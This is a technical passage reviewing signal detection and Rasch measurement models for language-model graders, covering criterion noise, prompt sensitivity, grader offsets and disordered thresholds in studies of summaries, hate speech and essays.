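A text's latent quality θⱼ is the same for all prompt variants, but each variant has its own discrimination and criteria. We can therefore attribute a change in ratings to the wording of the prompt instead of to the texts.

Each prompt came in four variants: the original, one with typos in five words ("tsak" for "task"), one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives ("assess" for "evaluate"). Seven models, run at temperature 0, rated news summaries from the SummEval dataset, dialogue from TopicalChat, chatbot answers from HelpSteer-2, and generated images, which they scored with a method called VIEScore. None of the tasks was about harm. Because of the temperature setting, each item had only one rating per variant, so the noise in the fitted model represents whatever the shared quality and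 the variants' criteria leave unexplained, rather than variation between repeated runs.

The diagnosis has two phases. Phase 1 needs no human ratings and uses two measures:

- *Prompt consistency* (C_V) starts from the variance of latent quality among texts with the same rating. Choi and colleagues average this over the ratings for each variant, then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. A value of 0.10 or less passes.
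- *Marginal reliability* (ρ) is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts and not uncertainty in the estimates. A value of 0.70 or more passes.

If reliability is acceptable but C_V is high, the grader is sensitive to the prompt. Low reliability suggests a more basic weakness.

Phase 2 compares passing graders with human raters on two measures, neither of which has a fixed cut-off. The breadth ratio is the distance in latent quality between a grader's highest-rated and lowest-rated texts, divided by the same distance for human raters. The Wasserstein distance is how far one would have to move the grader's distribution of latent quality to turn it into the human one.

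Neither phase is well suited to finding criterion shifts. If a reworded prompt raised all the criteria equally, ratings would fall, but the texts within each rating could be about as similar as before, and C_V might hardly change. In phase 2, Choi and colleagues treat a large distance with a breadth ratio near 1 as a sign that the grader is more lenient or strict than people. But they assume latent quality has the same mean and spread for every grader, so a uniformly lenient grader should differ from people mainly in its criteria, which the comparison leaves out.

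### Results by grader and task

No grader passed phase 1 on every attribute. The table gives the range of each measure over the four SummEval attributes and the five HelpSteer-2 attributes, and the number of the nine that passed both tests:

| Grader | SummEval C_V | SummEval ρ | HelpSteer-2 C_V | HelpSteer-2 ρ | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05–0.29 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.04–0.24 | 0.67–0.89 | 5 |
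| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07–0.25 | 0.55–0.91 | 0.03–1.08 | 0.68–0.87 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.12–0.40 | 0.54–0.81 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.08–0.16 | 0.66–0.92 | 0.25–0.78 | 0.60–0.89 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.07–0.17 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.28–0.45 | 0.49–0.85 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.15–0.22 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.20–0.39 | 0.58–0.88 | 0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.13–0.36 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.13–0.33 | 0.40–0.77 | 0 |

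On TopicalChat, the only passes were for groundedness, which is whether a reply uses the facts supplied to it. All seven graders had reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent on text, but their figures only partly support this. Qwen3-235B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-30B on SummEval but less consistent on three of the five HelpSteer-2 attributes.

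No grader passed when rating images. C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, although reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96. The graders' image ratings also had almost no correlation with human ratings, while the correlations for text were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. A grader can thus place items very precisely on a scale that isn't the one people have in mind. The same could happen with harm if θ turned out to measure how alarming a text sounds.

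The breadth ratio was above 1 for nearly every grader and attribute, which Choi and colleagues interpret as insensitivity. For Qwen3-30B, it was 1.03 on the coherence of HelpSteer-2 answers and 0.99 on their verbosity. It reached 3.47 to 4.40 for the visual quality of images edited from text instructions.

Changing the prompt or the scale helped in some cases. With detailed instructions and reasoning before the score, Qwen3-235B's C_V for the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but Qwen3-30B's rose from 0.18 to 0.23. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised the range of reliability for naturalness from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, and a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

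### When graders leave ratings unused

Choi and colleagues compare graders by latent quality rather than criteria because some graders use only part of the scale. Suppose grader A gives every rating from 1 to 5 and grader B gives only 3, 4 and 5. A's ratings yield four criteria, and B's yield two. B's boundary between 1 and 2 could be anywhere low enough that no text falls below it. The fitted discrimination also depends on which ratings occur, so they avoid comparing that too. But the model estimates a latent quality for every text, whichever ratings the grader used.

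Their own prompts may have added to the problem, since a SummEval prompt in the appendix calls for ratings from 1 to 3 but then gives a range of 1 to 5 in the output format.

Bayesian software may still report a value for a criterion that the ratings can't determine. One participant in Vuorre's data never gave a rating of 1, so the model's extremely low estimate of that person's lowest criterion came only from the prior assumptions.

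Leaving out the criteria is a serious loss for safety ratings, because a criterion shift is one of the two things an analyst wants to detect. Analysts can often avoid this problem by collapsing the scale at the published cutoff. Locating the criterion between 6 and 7 requires only some ratings on each side of it, even if the grader never gives a 2 or a 9.

### Linking a grader's scores to human ratings

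Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, keep the criteria in the comparison. In their model, called Bridge, each response has a latent score Zʰ for human preference, and an ordered logit model with people's own criteria turns it into human ratings. The grader has its own criteria and its own latent score:

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

X contains measurable features of the response, such as its length, and γ is how much each feature shifts the grader's score away from the human score.

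Fitting starts from the probability that the grader gives each rating, taken from its token probabilities or from 50 sampled runs with reasoning. It then finds the latent score for each response and the single set of criteria for all responses that best reproduce these probabilities. Finally, an ordered logit regression predicts human ratings from the latent scores. If a grader gives a response a 3 in 60% of runs and a 4 in 40%, the model treats all of that variation as noise around the response's score, because it assumes the criteria are fixed.

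The main experiment used six graders, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and two sets of human judgments, the 1-to-5 ratings in BigGen Bench and the choices between two answers in Chatbot Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Bridge without any features to between 20 and 320 human labels. On average across the graders, it predicted human judgments more accurately than the raw scores did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. It also matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the raw probabilities, and was clearly better on BigGen Bench.

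Without features, Zʰ is Zˡ divided by β, so if β is positive, Bridge does not change the grader's latent ranking of the responses. The gains must have come mostly from rescaling the scores and replacing the grader's criteria with human ones. This supports the fixed-criterion approach because it means a simple model with few labels can correct part of the disagreement between graders and people.

With features included, all six graders scored longer responses lower than people did. In this model, a feature's effect is equivalent to moving all the criteria for texts with that feature, so the result can't show whether the graders saw long responses as worse or held them to a stricter standard.

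### Criterion noise as lower discrimination

The main objection to a model with fixed criteria is that noise in a grader's criteria lowers its estimated discrimination, as in the earlier example of the wobbling criterion. A safety team might then replace a grader that only needed more stable criteria, which clearer descriptions of each rating may have provided.

Defenders of fixed criteria can reply that this mistake is harmless when only the ranking of texts matters. Noise that all the criteria share makes the ratings of every text noisier but leaves the mean impressions in the same order. In the graded response model, multiplying every θ and every criterion by the same positive number and dividing α by it changes no prediction, so the ranking does not depend on how large the noise is. The ranking is enough for someone who wants to remove the most harmful 5% of a set of training documents.

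Maia Polo and colleagues make a similar point about prediction, using Bridge fitted to simulated data in which the true relation between grader and human scores was curved. At a moderate distortion, predicted rating probabilities were off by 0.045 on average and β, whose true value was 1, by 0.27. When they doubled the distortion, the errors rose to 0.077 and 0.96. A wrong model can thus predict ratings fairly well while its parameters are badly off. A team that wants to know whether a new grader discriminates worse than the old one needs accurate parameter estimates.

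Even the ranking can be wrong if the criteria vary independently and cross. This can happen on the three-point scale when the lower criterion is always at 1, the upper one has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the impressions have no noise. Under Rule 1, a text at −2 gets a 2 whenever the upper criterion falls between −2 and 1, which happens on 42% of trials, and otherwise gets a 1. A text at 0.9 gets a 2 on only 4% of trials, because the upper criterion must fall between 0.9 and 1. The more harmful text therefore gets the lower average rating, 1.04 against 1.42. If the impressions are as noisy as the upper criterion, the largest such reversal shrinks to about 0.02 of a rating point.

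## The case for criteria that vary from trial to trial

Some researchers who study perception and memory argue that people can't keep a criterion constant from trial to trial, and that analysts who assume they can will underestimate what people perceive and remember. The main argument for fixed criteria is that they are convenient.

### Why a criterion would move

The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren included criterion noise in a theory of memory in 1968. When someone has to say whether a word is familiar, they compare the strength of their memory with a criterion, and both can vary from trial to trial. But if they only have to pick the more familiar of two words, they can compare the two strengths directly and don't need a criterion. Criterion noise should therefore make yes-or-no answers and ratings less accurate without affecting choices between two words.

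We can test whether criteria vary by comparing the area under the ROC curve with the share of correct choices when the grader chooses between two stimuli, one of each kind. If the criteria are fixed, the two figures must be equal. For the grader in the first worked example, with a d' of 1.5, both would be 0.86. If its criterion had a standard deviation of 1, the area would fall to 0.77, but the share of correct choices would not change. *Signal detection with criterion noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009) reviewed decades of such comparisons on people and found mixed results. In some experiments the two figures agreed fairly well, which Wickelgren had called "quite amazing".

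In 1984, Michel Treisman and T. C. Williams proposed a mechanism called criterion-setting theory. A long-term process uses experience to give the criterion a sensible starting point. Each trial then leaves a trace that moves the criterion slightly and fades over the following trials. Some traces make the last answer more likely to be repeated, which is useful when things tend to persist. Others pull the criterion toward the level of recent impressions, which keeps it where it can separate them.

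This kind of movement is systematic, since earlier trials partly predict it, but it looks like noise to an analyst who ignores the order of the trials. The theory fits an old finding that people give longer runs of the same response than they would if each trial were independent. However, Benjamin and colleagues concede that drifting attention could produce the same runs by biasing the impressions.

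If several criteria move separately, two of them might change places, and Torgerson's equation fails when they do. Treisman and Faulkner's 1985 paper "Can Decision Criteria Interchange Locations? Some Positive Evidence" reports some evidence that this happens. Benjamin and colleagues support the idea of criterion noise, but they think it unlikely that people maintain the boundaries of a confidence scale as separate entities.

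Models with moving criteria never became as popular as the classic theory. In *Decision noise*, Mueller and Weidemann (2008) suggest that this is because such models add complexity that is hard to accommodate or validate. They also point out that researchers rarely test even the classic theory's basic assumptions.

### Longer scales and poorer discrimination

Benjamin and colleagues argue that keeping a criterion in place takes memory, and that keeping several takes more. If so, people should seem to discriminate less well on a longer scale. In an experiment by Benjamin, Lee and Diaz (2008), people distinguished studied words from new ones best when they answered yes or no, less well on a 4-point scale, and worst on an 8-point scale. Benjamin, Tullis and Lee later gave each group of participants only one of these scales and again found poorer recognition on longer scales.

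In *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence*, Tekin and Roediger (2017) had 96 students judge whether words were old or new and then rate their confidence on a scale of 4, 5, 20 or 100 points. The average d' was 1.17 in the 4-point group and 0.89 in the 100-point group, but the differences between groups were well within chance. With faces, the 100-point group had the highest d'. However, d' was computed only from the old/new answers, which involved a single criterion whichever confidence scale followed. These results therefore don't contradict the earlier ones, since both are compatible with noise that arises when people have to use many criteria at once.

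### The dispute over recognition memory

To measure criterion noise, Benjamin and colleagues needed to change the noise in the impressions without affecting the criteria. They had 19 students study 210 words and then judge groups of one, two or four words on a 6-point scale from sure new to sure old. The words in a group were either all old or all new. If a student averages the impressions of n words, the variance of the average is 1/n of the variance for one word. But the student makes only one judgment per group, so the criterion noise should stay the same.

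Let μ be the distance between the mean impressions of old and new words. If new words have a standard deviation of 1, old words one of σ, and the criteria one of σ_c, then discrimination is

$$d_a = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+\sigma^2}{2n} + \sigma_c^2}}$$

where dₐ is a version of d' for unequal spreads. With no criterion noise, going from one word to four should double dₐ. With a lot of criterion noise, extra words help much less.

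The average dₐ was 0.64 for one word, 0.88 for two and 1.10 for four. If it had doubled from one word to four, it would have reached 1.28. Criterion noise would produce this kind of shortfall, but the shortfall is small. By the equation above, criterion noise large enough to explain it would lower dₐ for single words by only about 6%. Students could also have caused the shortfall by paying less attention to each word in a group of four.

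Benjamin and colleagues based their conclusion on fits to each student's ratings. They compared the models by AICc, which rises with poorer fit and with extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The noisy-criterion model averaged 116 and the fixed-criterion model 128, and the noisy model was the best of all those tested for 16 of the 19 students. Both models assumed that a student used the same average criteria for groups of one, two and four words. When the criteria could differ between group sizes, the fixed-criterion model scored better, at 146 against 154, but the extra parameters made both scores worse than before.

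Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, challenged this approach, arguing that existing methods confounded criterion noise with other factors. They reanalyzed the word-group data and ran a new experiment. They concluded that criterion noise in recognition memory was "of very low magnitudes" and that adding it did not significantly improve on the traditional model. Two of the three had just extended the corrected law with new decision rules, so they did not object to such models in principle.

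Benjamin replied in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013) that Kellen and colleagues had been too quick to reject every model in which the criteria were the same for all group sizes, and wrong to treat unconventional parameter values as proof that a model was false. He also questioned their experiment, which depended on the assumption that people have no bias when they rank items. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013) responded with further analyses under the same main title.

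The dispute is now mainly about how large criterion noise is. It could exist and still be too small to matter in recognition memory, and the modest shortfall for groups of four words is consistent with that. The model comparison can't settle this by itself, because its result depends on whether students kept the same criteria for every group size.

### Loudness and speech

In 2016, Rosner and Kochanski tested the corrected law on human ratings by reanalyzing two experiments by Schouten and van Hessen. Four listeners judged the loudness of ten tones and the position of eleven synthetic syllables on a continuum from "pak" through "tak" to "kak". After each sound, the listener placed a pointer on a bar labeled only at its ends. Each listener completed 400 trials per stimulus, an unusually large number, and the two experiments gave eight data sets. Rosner and Kochanski divided the bar into 10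 to 13 bins and treated the bins as ratings.

All the models assume that successive responses are independent, so Rosner and Kochanski first checked each data set for dependence. Three of the four loudness data sets showed it. In the worst case, the partial autocorrelation between one response and the next was 0.20, and in another the dependence extended back five trials. Rosner and Kochanski dropped all three data sets. Dropping them was correct for these models, but it also removed the listeners who showed the clearest signs of the trial-to-trial movement that criterion-setting theory describes.

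The model with varying criteria and a mixture of decision rules had a better AICc than the fixed-criterion model for four of the remaining five data sets. The exception was one of the speech data sets. The preferred decision rules differed between listeners and even within one listener. A mixture of Rules 2 and 3 best described that listener's loudness judgments, while Rule 1 alone best described their speech judgments.

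Rosner and Kochanski warned that 400 trials per stimulus were too few for completely reliable comparisons. They simulated 60 experiments of this size in which the judge used only one or two of the rules, and in 23 of them the AICc wrongly favored the full mixture of three. When they reran those 23 with 4,000 trials per stimulus, five errors remained. The rules that the AICc favored for particular listeners therefore deserve little trust.

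The same simulations gave better results for detecting whether criteria vary at all. When the simulated criteria were fixed, the AICc picked the fixed-criterion model in all 20 experiments. When they varied, it picked the fixed-criterion model with unequal spreads in only 4 of 70. Because mistakes were rare and favored fixed criteria, the result of four out of five is more convincing than the warning suggests.

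But the simulated impressions were always normally distributed, and real ones might not be. The listeners also only placed a pointer, and the analysts divided its positions into 10 to 13 categories afterwards. Some of the estimated criterion noise could be imprecision in placing the pointer.

Rosner and Kochanski also tried a model in which only the criteria vary. It did worse than the model with both kinds of noise on all five data sets, and its version with unequal criterion noise did worse than the fixed-criterion model on four. That version still explained at least 95% of the variance in the response proportions for four of the five data sets, so a close fit is poor evidence of whether the noise is in the criteria or in the impressions the stimuli make. For human listeners, at least, the comparisons support the usual assumption that the same stimulus makes a different impression each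 time.

### Repeated stimuli and biased criteria

Cabrera and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of noise. They showed observers the same images several times and asked for a rating each time. In an ordinary detection task, each trial shows a new image, so differences between images add to the variation in the responses. Repeating the images lets the model use how consistently an observer rates the same image, which a single pass can't measure. In simulations, they recovered both kinds of noise from such data, and they also applied the method to a visual detection task. This approach is more direct than changing the number of words in a group, because it doesn't depend on how people combine several impressions.

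*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a criterion moves away from the neutral point. In it, 319 people judged which of two squares contained more dots, with 100 in one and 85 in the other. In some conditions, a cue before or after the dots told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct, or would earn three times as many points. In another condition, they saw no cue and rated their confidence as low or high. Someone who reports "right" only when highly confident needs stronger evidence than someone who just picks a side, so the boundary between low and high confidence also works as a biased criterion.

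In nine of ten comparisons, d' was significantly lower at the biased criterion. It would have been the same at every criterion if criteria were fixed and impressions were normal with equal spreads. The average drop was largest for confidence ratings, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.43, and smallest for rewards announced after the dots, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.19. In four of the five conditions, people who shifted their criteria further tended to show larger drops. Unequal spreads could not easily explain the drops, because they would raise d' on one side of the neutral point and lower it on the other.

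Zheng and colleagues explained the drop with a model in which a criterion varies more the further it lies from the neutral point. The neutral criterion has no noise. The distance from it to each biased criterion is lognormally distributed and so always positive, which means the criteria can vary without crossing and no decision rule is needed for criteria out of order. The results therefore support criterion noise but not the independent normal criteria of the corrected law. In the fitted model, the noise was of similar size in all five conditions, and the drops differed mainly because the criteria had moved by different amounts.

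Lapses of attention could lower d' in a similar way. Suppose the true d' is 1.5, the criterion is fixed, and a person answers at random on 4% of trials. The measured d' is then 1.43 if the criterion is at the midpoint and 1.33 if it is one standard deviation higher, where a few random answers substantially increase the false alarms. Zheng and colleagues removed participants who failed attention checks, though this would not catch every lapse. They acknowledge that they can't identify the source of the noise and that each person completed few trials, between 100 and 150 per condition.

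### Consequences for a language-model grader

If a grader's criteria also become noisier away from the middle of the scale, as the dot experiment would suggest, its measured d' will depend on the cutoff. Suppose the true d' is 1.5, and the criterion has a standard deviation of 0.2 near the middle but 0.8 near the top. The measured d' would then be 1.47 at the middle cutoff and 1.17 at the top one. A developer who rewrote the prompt so that the grader flagged only extreme harm would see the measured d' fall even if the true d' stayed the same.

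Criterion noise would also distort the shape of the ROC curve. Benjamin and colleagues show that it pushes the slope of the z-score plot toward 1. If impressions of harmful text have a standard deviation of 1.5 and those of harmless text have a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 0.67 with fixed criteria and 0.78 with criteria that move together with a standard deviation of 1. The slopes below 1 that Cacioli found in language models could therefore understate how much the two spreads differ.

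Some of the human causes of criterion noise have no obvious counterpart in a grader. A grader that receives one text per call, with the scale written out in the prompt, has no earlier trials to influence it and doesn't have to keep its criteria in memory. Criterion-setting theory applies more naturally when a developer puts many texts into one conversation. A borderline request might then get a lower harm rating after ten very harmful requests than after ten harmless ones, and shuffling the order would reveal this effect.

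Token sampling can act exactly like criterion noise. Benjamin and colleagues show that a judge with a noisy criterion can behave just like one who answers at random, with a probability of "yes" that rises with the strength of the impression. A grader with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" answers at random in this way whenever the temperature is above 0. If the difference between the two logits counts as the impression, sampling at temperature T is equivalent to comparing that difference with a criterion whose logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81T.

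The findings on longer scales suggest prompting the grader to judge first whether a text is harmful and only then how harmful it is. The experiments on people don't show that this would help a language model, but a developer could easily compare the two formats on the same labeled texts. Large samples are also easier to collect from a language model than from people. Rosner and Kochanski thought that 4,000 trials per stimulus might require new designs that pool many people, whereas a developer can run one grader 4,000 times on the same text.

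## The case for a single offset per grader

The corrected law gives each of a grader's criteria its own noise. Test theorists in the tradition of Georg Rasch instead describe each grader by a single number, its offset. They know that some ratings won't fit this model, but they treat a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the rubric, the scale or the grader, not as a reason to add parameters.

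### A rating as a sum of parts

Rasch's model of 1960 was for tests with right and wrong answers, where the chance of success depends on a person's ability minus a question's difficulty. John Michael Linacre extended it in 1989 to cover raters. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a guide to Linacre's own software, gives the equation. For a harm grader it reads

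$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that grader j gives text n a rating of k and not k − 1 on rubric item i. The right side has four terms:

- θₙ is the harm level of the text.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the rubric item. An item about calls for genocide should have a higher value than one about insults, because only extreme texts earn a high rating on it.
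- λⱼ is the grader offset, or severity, so a higher value means fewer high ratings.
- τₖ is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k, known as a Rasch-Andrich threshold. All graders share it.

The unit is the logit, and a one-logit difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds at −1 and 1, and a text's harm level equals the difficulty of the item. A grader with an offset of 0 gives the three ratings with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. If the offset is −0.5, the probabilities become 12%, 55% and 33%.

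When two graders rate the same text on the same item, the comparison between them depends only on their offsets. If one grader is half a logit readier than another to give a higher rating to a mild insult, it must also be half a logit readier to do so for a bomb recipe. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter for language examiners, calls this property measurement invariance and describes it as the main advantage of Rasch models. It also means that a grader's total score contains all the information in the data about its offset. Models with a discrimination parameter, such as the graded response model, lack this property and are not Rasch models.

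### Misfit as a finding

Statisticians usually look for a model that fits their data. In the Rasch approach, as Winsteps describes it, ratings that don't fit the model distort the picture of the quantity being measured, and the analyst should find out why they don't fit.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this with news summaries in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They fitted the many-facet model separately to eight human raters and to 17 open-weight language models, all of which had rated 1,600 summaries on four dimensions. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. They then calculated how far, on average, the ratings of each summary on each dimension lay from the many-facet model's predictions. These gaps correlated at only 0.15 between people and language models. The mismatch was largest for consistency (whether a summary agrees with its source), where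 75% of summaries had a larger gap than the language models' overall median, against 51% for people. A developer could use such a result to decide which cases to send to a human. However, the gaps don't show their cause, since noisy criteria, differences in discrimination and disagreement about a summary could all produce them.

Critics object to privileging one model in this way. *Rasch still does not fit* points out that the Rasch model is one of infinitely many latent trait models, and that another can fit the same test answers equally well while giving people very different ability estimates. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, defend the model by comparing it with physical measurement, where one more unit adds the same amount however much there already is. That is a good reason to want additive ratings, but it doesn't show that a particular grader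 produces them.

The Rasch attitude is practical for someone designing a new harm rubric, who can rewrite an item or merge two rating categories and run the grader again. It is less helpful for explaining why last month's ratings fell, because those ratings came from the old rubric, with any faults it had.

### Nine graders and hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 human annotators. The annotators answered ten rubric items about each comment, from its general sentiment to whether it dehumanizes a group or calls for genocide. Nine language models answered the same items for a reference set of 70 comments from the corpus, each with more than 200 human annotations, and for a larger set of 5,990 comments.

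Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the model to the human ratings alone. They then held the comments' hatefulness and the items' difficulties at the human values and estimated only the language models' offsets and thresholds. All nine offsets were below the median human's, meaning the models tended to rate the same comments as more hateful. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median human, with an offset of −0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 had −0.49 and GPT-OSS 120B had −0.76. Compared with an offset of zero, an offset of −0.76 doubles the odds of giving the higher of any two neighboring ratings.

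In a wider set of 33 models, the offset correlated at 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, and more capable models tended to flag less. But four developers made 25 of the models, and eight were versions of Claude, so these are not 33 independent cases. Sachdeva and Boudol also mention changes in training over time and the spread of reasoning models as possible explanations.

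The offset depended on the prompt as well as the model. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, and most models then gave lower ratings. The effect was significant for the four least capable of the nine models, with odds ratios from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of a higher rating fell by almost half. The reversed prompt also dropped an example from the item on dehumanization, which may explain part of the effect. Asking each item in a separate call changed most offsets only slightly, but MiniMax M2.5's went from −0.40 to −1.03.

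A single offset also hid differences between rubric items. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each grader on each item, 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine graders were more likely to say that a comment was hate speech overall than their offsets predicted, but they were mostly less likely to say yes on dehumanization, violence and genocide. For example, 75% of people considered a comment about violence against disabled people genocidal, but only 11% of the language models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most severe items more literally. One offset averages these opposite tendencies, so a safety team that measured it on an overall harm item could badly misjudge how the same grader rates specific severe harms.

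Ratings also shifted with the group a comment targeted. When the model included an extra term for each pair of grader and target group, 82 of the 126 terms were significant. All nine graders were readier than expected to find hate in comments about Muslims, and they were generally more reluctant with comments about gay people. Since the scale came from human ratings, a tendency shared by all the graders could instead reflect one in the human annotators. Like any shift estimated from ratings alone, the extra terms also can't distinguish a lower standard for hate from a stronger impression of it.

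### Disordered thresholds and crossing criteria

Sachdeva and Boudol found that the language models' thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were in no consistent order. For some steps, the threshold for a higher rating was below the threshold for a lower one. Yet the models largely agreed with each other. On the violence item, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.758 for the models and 0.697 for people. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that agreement alone can't show that a rating scale works.

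Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds do not by themselves support the corrected law, in which criteria change places from trial to trial, because a threshold is a different quantity from a Thurstonian criterion. García-Pérez (2017) explains the difference in *An Analysis of (Dis)Ordered Categories, Thresholds, and Crossings*. In a model with fixed criteria, each criterion is the harm level at which a text is as likely to be rated above a given rating as at or below it, so the criteria are always in order. A Rasch-Andrich threshold is the harm level at which two neighboring ratings are equally likely, however likely the other ratings are, and these thresholds can fall in any order.

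Linacre (1999), in *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)*, gives an example of disordered thresholds. About 100 people work in a building, and someone regularly records whether fewer than 100, exactly 100 or more than 100 are inside. "Exactly 100" belongs in the middle, but it will rarely be recorded. Because the middle category is never the most likely one, its two thresholds are in reverse order.

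A grader with perfectly steady criteria can do the same thing. Suppose its criteria on a three-point scale are fixed at −0.2 and 0.2, and its impressions have a standard deviation of 1. The middle rating is most common for a text with a mean impression of 0, and even then its probability is only

$$\Phi(0.2) - \Phi(-0.2) = 0.16$$

The other two ratings each have a probability of 42%. As the mean impression rises, a 2 becomes as likely as a 1 only at about 1.25, where a 3 is by far the most likely rating. By symmetry, a 3 becomes as likely as a 2 at about −1.25. The two crossing points are therefore in reverse order, although the criteria never move. On a three-point scale, this happens whenever the criteria are less than about 0.86 standard deviations apart.

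Conversely, criteria can swap while the crossing points stay in order. In the earlier example with criterion means of −0.5 and 0.5, the criteria swapped on 24% of trials, but under Rule 1 a text in the middle of the scale still got the middle rating more often than either of the others. So the order of the thresholds is a poor test of the corrected law, whether or not they are in order.

The thresholds on the violence item are probably disordered for a more ordinary reason. A comment usually either calls for violence or doesn't, but the graders had five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If they mostly used the ends of the scale, they would rarely have chosen the options in between, which could disorder the thresholds even while agreement remained high. Something similar seems to have happened with human raters, since their scale worked better after the item was reduced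 to two responses.

Rasch theorists disagree about how serious disordered thresholds are. Some call them an anomaly, but *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* argues that an adjacent-category model doesn't need ordered thresholds to be an ordered model. Winsteps' *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a help page for the software that Sachdeva and Boudol used, says that disordered thresholds only indicate a narrow category and don't violate the model. It recommends merging ratings if the narrow category causes practical problems. For a 10-point harm grader that almost never gives a 6, that could mean merging 5 and 6, which would leave a published cutoff at 7 unchanged.

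### One number per grader, tested on essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a large test of grader offsets, with hypotheses registered before data collection. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Each essay received five scores of up to 200 points, for a maximum total of 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from four sets, all already scored by two trained human raters.

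On the Portuguese essays, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6), but their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the most and least generous models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained humans differed by about 1%. A range over eleven models will naturally exceed a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the models' offsets was still at least seven times that of the human pair on every set.

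New versions of a model also brought new offsets:

| Change of grader | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

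All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, but the correlations, which ignore any constant difference in scores, hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if a new version mainly changed the offset, and it is the audit's best evidence for describing a grader by one number. However, errors in the human scores could have hidden small changes in discrimination.

The variance breakdown is less favorable to a single offset, which captures only about half of the lasting differences between graders. Differences between the essays themselves, including their prompts, accounted for 60.2% of the variance in total scores, and variation across repeated calls accounted for 7.8%. The graders' average levels accounted for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from particular graders consistently favoring particular essays, and 1.0% from graders favoring particular essay prompts. The offsets had a standard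 deviation of 64 points, and the remaining essay-specific differences had a standard deviation of 59 points.

Sunkavalli also checked whether the offset was the same for weak and strong essays. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this gap is an artifact. An essay often lands in the top fifth partly because its human rater was generous, so almost any other grader will score it lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first human rater's score and compared the models with the second rater.

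On two of the four essay sets, all eleven models became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays got better. The median slopes were −0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5 and −3.28 on one with a range of 12. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the direction reversed. So on some tasks, subtracting a constant from a grader's scores won't align them with human scores.

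This doesn't quite refute the Rasch model, because its offset is constant in logits, not in points. On a yes-or-no item, an offset of one logit lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, but 95% only to 87% and 5% only to 2%. A constant offset can therefore produce different gaps in points at different levels of quality, which could account for some of the 14.3%. But it can't raise the scores of weak texts while lowering those of strong ones. The Portuguese essays showed that pattern, but their human scores were too unreliable for the result to be conclusive. The item effects in the hate speech study are harder to attribute to a constant offset, because Sachdeva and Boudol estimated them in logits.

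The essay offsets also depended on the form of the rubric. When the graders gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score, their positions relative to people shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, with some becoming harsher and others more generous. An offset thus seems specific to the combination of grader, rubric and prompt, so a team would have to measure it again after changing the rubric or prompt.

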